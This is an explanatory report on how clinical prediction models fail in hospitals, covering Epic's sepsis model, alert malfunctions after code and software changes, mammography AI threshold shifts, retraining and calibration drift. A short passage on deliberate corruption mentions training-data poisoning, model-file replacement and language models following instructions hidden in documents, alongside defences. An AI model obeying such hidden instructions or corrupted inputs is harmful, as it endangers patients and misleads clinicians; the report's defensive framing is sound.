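Epic also disputed that the model was secret, because administrators at customer hospitals can see the full formula. But the researchers had complained more broadly of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", and letting paying customers see the formula does not resolve that complaint.

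### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Much of the gap between the two sets of figures probably comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore trained its model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, as a proxy for sepsis itself, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would count as not having it.

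The Michigan team used definitions closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These also relied partly on codes, since a patient could qualify with a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ damage. Singh criticized Epic for using an imprecise definition with little clinical meaning, not for miscalculating. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic's spokesperson correctly said that sepsis has no single, universally accepted definition.

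Results from other evaluations of the first version varied a lot. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) found it moderately accurate in a five-hospital system, and more accurate than the early-warning score already in use there. A later study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes reported an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Researchers at Northwell Health searched for external validations of Epic's tools from January 2018 to August 2025, and TechTarget reports that their pooled AUC for the sepsis model was 0.65, so Michigan's result was fairly typical.

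### Inputs that reveal what clinicians already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, antibiotics and a test for lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen). These orders go into the patient's record, and Epic's first model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. The score could rise because the doctor had already acted. The alert that followed would count as a correct prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is meant to predict.

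Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated the accuracy of a sepsis prediction model in three ways. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than random, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a lactate test.

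At that last stage, about 5% of the model's alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all the hospitalisations, so a doctor could have done as well by picking patients at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had begun testing or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

The calculation has weaknesses. Some of the fall may come from thin data instead of leakage, because the record contains fewer test results early in a stay. Doctors also order lactate tests for reasons other than sepsis. But a separate study of data from 2019 and 2020 came to a similar conclusion. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis".

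### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic also adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, a large improvement on the old version, which ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 when run in the background on the same patients. The new version also did much better than the old one when the researchers discounted predictions made after clinicians had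 begun to act, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90.

However, they do not make the score portable. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37. A score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, and neither hospital could have learned its threshold from the other's results. False alarms also remained common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. At Michigan, the researchers also had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, and Epic advises against relying on the score until one is available.

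Sepsis-3 does not entirely remove the old circularity either. Researchers usually identify a "suspected infection" from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a case that no clinician treated still does not count. The new model's alerts were also already live at all four systems, so they may have prompted some of the orders that later confirmed them. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

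In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem by running the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, without showing clinicians its scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under one from the CDC. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. Anyone comparing two sepsis models therefore needs to check first that both were tested against the same definition of sepsis.

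The overall AUC of 0.89 is also higher than the AUC for patients who were harder to rank. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and these included only 374 of the 5,832 sepsis cases. It is easy to rank someone with a sprained wrist below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up three quarters of the cases, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order, although they write in their discussion that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis.

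How researchers count predictions can matter as much as the definition. Most studies take the highest score from each hospital stay and test whether it separates patients with sepsis from the rest, but a nurse has to respond to alerts as they come. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint covering 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 using the highest scores. When they tested every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, it was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

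Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later true one. They tested the standard version of the model, without local retraining, which may explain part of the poor result. The locally trained versions in the two larger studies reached AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when researchers judged individual predictions over the following 4 to 12 hours.

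Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

### What evidence exists before a model reaches patients

Hospitals installed the first Epic model years before independent researchers published a large test of it. Public evidence on patients' outcomes is also scarce for software that the FDA has reviewed. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Lunde could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from its start. Twelve had posted results, and three had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

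Part of the reason is that devices usually reach the US market through a clearance process in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This process seldom requires a trial of whether patients do better.

The other 1,354 devices may still be accurate. A manufacturer can measure sensitivity and specificity on stored scans without registering a trial, and a registry search may miss trials that do not name the product. For some software, such as a program that measures the size of a heart chamber, a trial with deaths as the outcome would be excessive.

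A sepsis score can also be accurate and still do no good if it only flags patients whose doctors are already treating them. A mediocre score might save lives on a ward where nobody is watching for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes with an Epic sepsis model. It reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts, but it compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes. If staff had started to notice and code milder cases, the death rate among coded patients would have fallen even if the alerts had saved nobody.

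Lunde's count implies that hospitals buy most of these devices based on accuracy tests alone, and accuracy tests on stored data are worst at detecting the faults described here. The pneumothorax model had an AUC of 0.87 on such a test, and a buyer could not have told from that number that the model did much worse for patients without a chest drain.

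## How do changes in data feeds and software versions corrupt a model's output?

Even a well-built model can lose its integrity because it depends on other systems that keep changing. A laboratory may buy a new analyser, a pharmacy may reorganise its drug list, or the maker of the record system may release an upgrade. The people who make these changes usually have good reasons but often do not know which alerts and models use the data.

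### How a missing blood test turns into a low risk score

The following example is invented. A sepsis model has a single input, the patient's blood lactate in millimoles per litre, and calculates

log-odds = −4 + lactate

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of sepsis divided by the chance of no sepsis. The software converts it into a risk with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), and an alert fires if the risk is 20% or more. A patient with a lactate of 4, which is worryingly high, has a log-odds of 0 and a risk of 50%, so the alert fires.

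Then the connection to the laboratory fails. The model can't run without a number, so the input software fills in a typical lactate value of 1. The log-odds becomes −3 and the risk reads 4.7% for every patient, including one with a lactate of 8 whose risk should read 98%. The alert can't fire for anyone until somebody repairs the connection.

Filling in a typical value is often sensible. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried, so a patient without a result is probably fairly well, and 1 is a reasonable guess. If the doctor ordered the test but the result never arrived, that reasoning fails and 1 is a poor guess. The software treats both patients the same way unless someone has programmed it to look for orders without results.

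Now suppose the connection works, but the laboratory starts reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre, which makes every number about nine times as large. The sick patient's 4 becomes 36, and a range check that rejects any lactate above 30 will catch the error immediately. The same check will miss a healthy patient whose 1 has become 9, since very sick people do have a lactate of 9, and the model will give that patient a risk of 99%. But staff will soon complain if healthy patients throughout the hospital have sepsis alerts. The filled-in 1 causes neither a rejected value nor a complaint, because it is one of the most common lactate results.

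### Four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Changes in data feeds and software versions also caused trouble for hospital alerts that used no machine learning. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. All four involved hand-written rules in an outpatient record system that the hospital had built.

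The first rule was for patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive. If a patient had taken it for at least a year and had no thyroid test from the past year, an alert suggested one. In November 2009, the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Alerts continued for patients already on the drug, who kept the old code, but not for those who started it afterwards and had the new one.

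For the first year this made no difference, because the rule did not yet apply to any of the new patients. The number of alerts then fell slowly as earlier patients came off the drug and new ones replaced them. In February 2013, Wright used this alert to demonstrate the system to other researchers, and it failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

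The team then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. One alert, which prompted doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011, while the matching alerts for other ages carried on normally. The hospital's change log had no entry for the alert's rule since 2006. A bug had made a separate automatic log useless for reconstructing what happened, so the team restored old backup tapes. The tapes showed that someone had added two conditions to the rule, on the child's gender and smoking status, without specifying which answers counted. The software treated the incomplete conditions as false, so the rule could not fire. Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording the change. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule.

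The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. In one, a software upgrade tidied the code that handled reminders, which should have had no effect on them. Reminders then appeared for the wrong patients. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy, for example, showed reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear. In the other, the hospital relied on a separate service to sort drugs into classes. After someone restarted its server, the service stopped classifying any drugs as antiplatelets, the class that includes aspirin. An alert then recommended an antiplatelet for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one.

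| Alert | Duration | Estimated effect | How people found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | More than 3 years | 9,774 alerts missing | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | From graphs, after the fault had ended |
| All reminders, after the upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users reported it immediately |
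| Antiplatelet drugs | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users reported it almost immediately |

The faults that removed alerts lasted for years, while those that added alerts lasted for days or weeks. An unwanted alert annoys doctors, who may report it, but few doctors notice when an alert they were not expecting is missing. Repairs can still be slow after doctors complain. In the antiplatelet case, the hospital needed several weeks to trace the problem to the drug classification service.

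The researchers estimated these counts by fitting a trend to each alert's normal periods and comparing it with the number of alerts that fired. The same alert can fire many times for one patient, so the number of patients was much smaller, and the researchers did not report whether any of them were harmed.

To find out if other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 11 saw four or more a year. The most common causes were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each reported by 18 officers. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only nine from ongoing tests of the system. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

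The officers answered an invitation on a professional mailing list, and those who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, so 93% is a poor estimate of the share of all hospitals affected. Still, it is enough to show that Brigham and Women's was not unusual.

### The same faults in commercial systems

A hospital that writes its own record system might make mistakes that a commercial vendor would not. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, therefore looked for malfunctions at Oregon Health & Science University, which used Epic's software. They searched five years of data on 226 alerts for odd patterns and found 21 such patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had explanations other than a malfunction, and nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any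 of the four malfunctions.

One of those alerts applied to patients in a blood-cancer clinic whose records lacked a height, which doctors need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It stopped in March 2014 because its rule referred to a department that was no longer active in the record system. Departments in that system are mainly labels for scheduling and billing. Another alert, which reminded staff to give a flu vaccine before discharge, was off for two winters because nobody switched it back on.

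Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will have one or two new malfunctions a year, based on four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert in use for one month). The estimate is probably too low, since some of the nine unexplained patterns may also have been malfunctions.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, later collected 68 cases from 14 US sites, most of which used commercial record systems. In 31 cases, the alert had worked and then broken. Ten of the 68 arose because someone introduced a new code or term without updating the rule. For example, a laboratory adopted a newer thyroid test and changed the test's code from "TSH" to "TSH3". An alert that checked for the old code then prompted doctors to order the test for patients who had just had it.

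Six cases arose because the values stored under a code changed. At one site, the record system began storing weight in kilograms instead of pounds, which disrupted every rule that used weight in a calculation. This unit error is harder to catch than the one in the lactate example because a 70-kilogram adult now appears to weigh 70 pounds, which passes a range check wide enough to include children.

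At another hospital, a connection fault cut off an outside service that advised doctors on whether the scans they ordered were appropriate. The service normally produced more than 1,000 alerts a day, but for four days it produced none. Nobody complained, and the hospital found the fault only because it automatically monitored the number of alerts.

In 33 of the 68 cases, alerts fired when they should not have, and in 18 they failed to fire when they should have. Missing alerts may be undercounted, because users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and users mostly report alerts they can see.

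*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that involved only the codes for how a patient takes a drug. Some produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones. A common mistake was to include routes by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body, as with many nasal sprays.

### What learned models add

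All of these were hand-written rules, so silent failure does not require machine learning. Learned models are subject to the same faults, which are harder to find in them. A model trained to identify amiodarone by code 40 will also miss it under code 7099.

An analyst who suspects a fault in the amiodarone rule can open it, read the number 40 and see that it is out of date. She can also create a test patient who should trigger the alert and check whether it appears. With a model that combines hundreds of inputs, she usually can't say what score a test patient should get, so this test tells her much less.

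A broken rule also tends to stop firing or to fire for almost everyone, and either change shows up on a graph of daily alerts. If a model with 100 inputs loses one, it keeps producing scores, but they are slightly wrong. Some patients near the threshold lose an alert and others gain one, so the daily total may hardly change.

Models that read scans can also pick up features that nobody chose as inputs, like the metal markers in the pneumonia X-rays. A change in how a scanner processes its images can therefore alter the model's output even if a radiologist sees no difference.

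### New scanners and new scanner software

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports a test of Mia, a commercial program that looks for breast cancer, on stored mammograms from 55,916 screening visits in the Grampian region of Scotland. Mia gives each set of images a score from 0 to 1, and a score above a threshold means that the woman should be recalled for more tests. At the manufacturer's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service actually recalled.

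After the manufacturer calculated a new threshold for the site, the researchers noticed that Mia's recall rate had jumped partway through the three years, on a different date for each X-ray machine. Mia had not changed, but information stored with the images showed that each jump matched an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards.

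The upgrade is a convincing explanation because the jump came on different dates on different machines. A change in the women being screened, or across the whole service, should have affected all the machines at once. The radiologists' results also hardly changed. Two people read each mammogram, and the first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

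The remedy was to use two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from the old software and 0.4319 for images from the new. With these, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women and found 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 5.4% and 86.1% for the first reader. Too few women with cancer had been screened since the upgrade to set the second threshold, so the manufacturer needed images from 35 more. At this group's cancer rate of about 8 in 1,000, a service has to screen more than 4,000 women to find 35 cases. A hospital that waits to collect them after an upgrade will use the wrong threshold in the meantime.

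Nobody was harmed, because the study used old images. If Mia had been in live use, the radiologists would probably have noticed a threefold rise in recalls within days. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because the program would miss cancers. Some would be found only months or years later, when the women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.

More recent evidence suggests that Mia is not the only product with this problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on images from 115,973 women at five British screening services. Many of the researchers work for Google. Performance was similar on machines from three manufacturers, but it differed between two Hologic models. The system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer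 Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. The Scottish machines were also Selenia Dimensions. A hospital that checks only whether a program supports its brand of scanner could easily miss this difference.

Kelly and colleagues also ran the system at 12 sites in London without letting it affect patients' care. The trial took place in 2023, but they had set the system's threshold using images from 2016. In roughly the first two weeks, the system recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Equipment is only one possible cause, since the women and the way the services worked may also have changed in seven years. The system ranked women about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, so a hospital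 that tracked only the AUC would not have detected the problem.

Setting a separate threshold for each machine helps only partly. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, doing this for three devices reduced the number of mammograms the AI flagged by nearly a third. Radiologists would still have had at least twice as many cases to discuss in conference as under the screening programme's existing system.

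Changing a scan's file format can change a model's output. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, exported the same eye scan in three formats and gave each copy to a model that outlines the layers of the eye. The copies' pixels differed only slightly, but the model outlined the first correctly, drew a broken outline of the retina on the second and failed to trace a membrane properly on the third. One scan doesn't show how often this happens. But Ong and colleagues add that upgrading a widely used program for storing eye scans changed the resolution of exported images and the outlines that came with them, so a clinic could have this problem without choosing to change format.

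### When retraining changes the errors

If a model no longer suits its data, developers can often fix it by retraining, which means fitting the formula again on newer records. Ong and colleagues describe a model that measured a layer of blood vessels at the back of the eye. Its developers had trained it on healthy eyes, and in diseased eyes it sometimes mistook a swelling for the layer. After retraining on diseased eyes, its outline closely matched one an expert had drawn by hand.

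A model that is taught something new may get worse at something it used to do well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question how to teach this model about diseased eyes without making it worse on healthy ones. A fitted formula has no separate part for each kind of patient, so developers can't correct how it handles one kind and leave the others unchanged, as a programmer often can by editing a rule.

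A retrained model can be better on average and still make a hospital's care worse, because clinicians learn how a model behaves and adjust to it. In another invented example, a ward has 100 patients with sepsis, 50 with a fever and 50 without. The old model catches 45 of those with a fever but only 25 of those without. Knowing this, the nurses check patients without a fever themselves and find 20 of the 25 that the model missed. Together, the model and the nurses catch 90 patients.

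The retrained model catches 38 patients with a fever and 40 without, or 78 in total, up from 70. The nurses still trust the model with feverish patients and check the others, where they find 8 of the 10 it missed. The nurses and the model together now catch 86 patients, four fewer than with the old model.

The nurses could adapt if someone told them which kinds of patients the old model caught and the new one misses. They could not work this out from an announcement that sensitivity has risen from 70% to 78%. Developers can find out with a regression test, running both versions on the same stored cases and comparing the results case by case. Ong and colleagues want such tests to become routine, along with a clear record of each version. The test works only for groups that the stored cases include, and someone still has to pass the results on to the ward.

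Retraining can also build an old data fault into the new model. If the lactate connection was broken for half the period the training records cover, many patients with sepsis will appear to have had a lactate of 1. The retrained model will give lactate less weight than it should. When someone repairs the connection, the scores will change again.

### Updates by a supplier

Hospitals often do not control when a model changes. A manufacturer may release a new version of an image reader much like any other software update, and in the United States it can get some kinds of change approved in advance. The hospital can at least check the version number and test the new version against the old one. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study that compared two versions of one commercial product, using sets of mammograms from a scheme that tests the skills of human readers in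 the British screening programme. This let the researchers compare both versions with a large group of trained people. The sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, which makes it easier to compare how many cancers each version finds but harder to judge how many women each would recall in a real clinic.

A tool built on another company's language model can change without a new version number. The tool's maker writes the instructions and the screens that doctors see, but the tool sends each doctor's question over the internet to the model's supplier and displays the answer that comes back. If the supplier replaces or adjusts the model, the answers change, although neither the hospital nor the tool's maker has done anything. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists such a "silent update" as a distinct type of failure. Bajaj is an independent researcher who writes about AI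 systems of all kinds, so the list doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals.

An update can cause failures simply by changing a language model's wording. For example, a tool might show a red flag whenever the model's answer contains the words "high risk". If the updated model writes "elevated risk" instead, the red flags stop, even though its assessments of risk may be as accurate as before, or more so.

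Many suppliers let customers choose a fixed, dated version of a model, which prevents most surprises of this kind. But they eventually withdraw old versions, so the tool's maker has to move to a newer one. The maker must then retest the whole tool, because instructions that worked well with one model may work badly with the next.

### Deliberate corruption

An attacker, or an employee with access, could also corrupt a model on purpose by altering the data it receives, putting false examples into its training data or replacing the model file. Language models may also follow instructions hidden in a document they are processing. Access controls limit who can change the data, and a digital fingerprint reveals whether anyone has altered the model file since its developers approved it. The fingerprint cannot detect training data that was already false at that point. The effects of tampering can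 resemble those of an accidental fault, but an attacker can choose values that pass the range checks and affect only a few patients, which a broken laboratory connection would do only by coincidence.

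## How do changes in patients and medical practice degrade a model?

A model can also lose integrity while every data feed works and nobody changes the software. Its formula describes how illness looked in one set of patients under the treatments of the time. The formula stays the same when the patient population ages, an epidemic arrives or surgeons get better at operating.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

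Statisticians describe these changes with two symbols. X stands for a patient's inputs, such as age, temperature and blood results. Y stands for the outcome, such as whether the patient has sepsis. The joint distribution, P(X, Y), gives the share of patients with each combination of inputs and outcome, and there are two ways to factor it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The bar means "given". A risk score estimates P(Y|X), the risk of the outcome for patients with particular inputs. P(X|Y) is how common those inputs are among patients with the outcome, or among patients without it.

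Suppose a model has one input, fever. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have a fever, and 60 of those have sepsis. Of the 800 without a fever, 40 have sepsis. The share of patients with both fever and sepsis is 6%, which can be calculated in two ways. A fifth of patients have a fever and 30% of those have sepsis, which gives 0.2 × 0.3. A tenth of patients have sepsis and 60% of those have a fever, which gives 0.1 × 0.6.

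In covariate shift, the mix of patients, P(X), changes, while the probability of the outcome for a given kind of patient, P(Y|X), stays the same. If a nearby emergency department closes and its patients come to this hospital, 400 in every 1,000 patients might now have a fever, but 30% of patients with a fever still have sepsis. A model that gives a risk of 30% to patients with a fever and 5% to those without is still right about both groups. Covariate shift does harm mainly when a model was never accurate for some kind of patient and that kind becomes common. For example, if the training data included very few people over 90, the model may give them inaccurate scores. Those errors affect few patients until a nursing home opens nearby and the hospital starts to see many more people of that age.

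In prevalence shift, also known as prior shift or label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for analysing dataset shift, gives seasonal illness as an example. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, sepsis falls from 10% to 2%, but 60% of patients with sepsis and about 16% of the others still have a fever. Now 12 patients have a fever with sepsis and 152 have a fever without it, so the risk of sepsis for a patient with a fever has dropped from 30% to 7%.

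So P(Y|X) also changes under prevalence shift, but the odds of sepsis shrink by the same factor for every patient, to about 18% of their old value, with or without a fever. A developer who knows the new prevalence can therefore correct all the scores with a single number.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) that prevalence alone does not explain. Fernández-Narro and colleagues give the example of a new treatment that alters how a disease progresses. If doctors start giving a better antibiotic to everyone with a fever, these patients' risk of sepsis might fall from 30% to 10% while everyone else's stays at 5%. No single correction will work, because the old scores are now too high for patients with a fever but still right for everyone else.

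A new definition of the outcome can have the same effect even if the patients do not change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, gives the example of the 2016 move to the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic adopted for its second model. A patient with an infection, a fever and a racing heart but healthy organs had sepsis under the old definition but not under the new one.

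Researchers define "concept drift" and "data drift" in different ways. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" for the effect of changing data on a model's performance. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) uses it for any change in inputs, outcomes or the relation between them. Ong and colleagues use "data drift" when a model underperforms because its new data do not match its old data, even if the only change is that another hospital has started to use it. A report of concept drift may therefore mean only that the model's performance got worse.

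### When an illness becomes rarer

The model in the 1,000-patient example at the start had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. When 100 of the 1,000 patients were ill, 47% of its alarms were true. If only 20 are ill, and ill and healthy patients each look the same in the data as before, sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and 90%, but the numbers of true and false alarms change.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
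|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms are true, so the positive predictive value has fallen to 14%. A nurse who used to find an ill patient in roughly one of every two alarms now finds one in every seven, and she may reasonably start to respond more slowly.

Most summary figures do not reveal the problem. The AUC stays the same, and accuracy rises from 89.0% to 89.8%. Alarms fall from 170 to 114, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

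When an illness becomes rarer or more common, its typical appearance often changes too, so earlier estimates of a model's sensitivity and specificity may no longer be accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of several models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The models' AUCs were also higher at the specialist centres, at 0.90 to 0.95 compared with 0.85 to 0.93. This may be because specialists see more advanced tumours, which are easier to tell from harmless ones.

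### Why the ranking holds while the risks drift

Suppose better anaesthesia halves every patient's risk of dying in heart surgery. A model built before the change still ranks the patients correctly, so its AUC barely changes, but its predicted risks are now twice the real ones. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* defines this growing gap between predicted and observed event rates as calibration drift.

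Something similar happened to EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and EuroSCORE's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction was 7.6%. EuroSCORE had gone from predicting 1.4 deaths for each actual death to predicting 2.7. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

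The predictions rose because the patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. The study suggests that better care may have made surgeons more willing to operate on such people. If so, the improvements in care that lowered the death rate also raised the predictions. A hospital that judged itself against EuroSCORE in 2011 could have had a death rate well above the national average and still concluded that it was doing better than expected.

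More complex models have the same problem. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a study by Davis and colleagues, who used several methods, from ordinary regression to neural networks, to fit models for kidney injury to 2003 records from US veterans' hospitals. They then tested the models on patients admitted up to 2012. The AUCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

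Williams and colleagues show how calibration drift affects hospital bed planning. They fitted a model to 133,814 visits to an emergency department in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, to predict from the triage nurse's notes on arrival whether a patient would be admitted. They then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. By AUC, the model improved, from 0.860 on the original data to an average of 0.875 on the later visits. But the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points.

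A bed manager can add up the admission risks of everyone in the department to forecast how many beds the patients will need. On the original data, this forecast was almost exactly right on average. Over the following six years, it was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. The department saw about 208 patients a day, so an error of less than 4 percentage points in each patient's risk, all in the same direction, is enough to put the forecast off by seven beds. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers had fitted the model to the original data. But the model also fell further behind retrained versions as the years passed, so the model's age explains at least part of the error.

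Retraining every six months cut the error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. The retrained models' forecasts still got worse over time. Each retraining used all the data since 2016, and Williams and colleagues suggest that the old visits may have outweighed recent changes. All the measures deteriorated most in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19.

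Kopanitsa found a similar order of events in four systems that clinicians at one large health care organisation were using. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of the study. The table shows two of the systems.

| | Before use | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration warning: AUC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Deterioration warning: calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
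| Sepsis warning: AUC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Sepsis warning: calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

In both systems, the calibration slope, ideally 1, had clearly fallen within six months, while the AUC had changed by only 0.01. A third system, for outpatient diagnosis, declined more slowly. The fourth, which predicted outcomes from scans, lost more of its AUC than the others, so calibration does not always decline the most.

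Kopanitsa also found that missing inputs and late data were more strongly linked to poor calibration than changes in patients' demographics were. This fits the broken data feeds described earlier and suggests that hospitals should not attribute every decline to changes in their patients. But the finding is a correlation in four anonymous systems, studied by a single author, and other researchers cannot easily check it.

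The AUC can shift too, because it depends on how varied the patients are, and similar patients are hard to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite an evaluation of 104 models for cardiovascular disease in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 on the developers' data to 0.64 on new data. About a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike. If a hospital starts to admit a narrower range of patients, its model's AUC could fall even if every predicted risk is still correct.

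### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Calibration usually drifts over years, but in spring 2020 the mix of patients in hospitals changed within weeks. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained that the first version of Epic's sepsis model, the one that did poorly in Michigan's own validation, was producing too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19.

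In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the nurses were right and whether other hospitals had seen the same thing. They collected the model's scores at 24 hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, with at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

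| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
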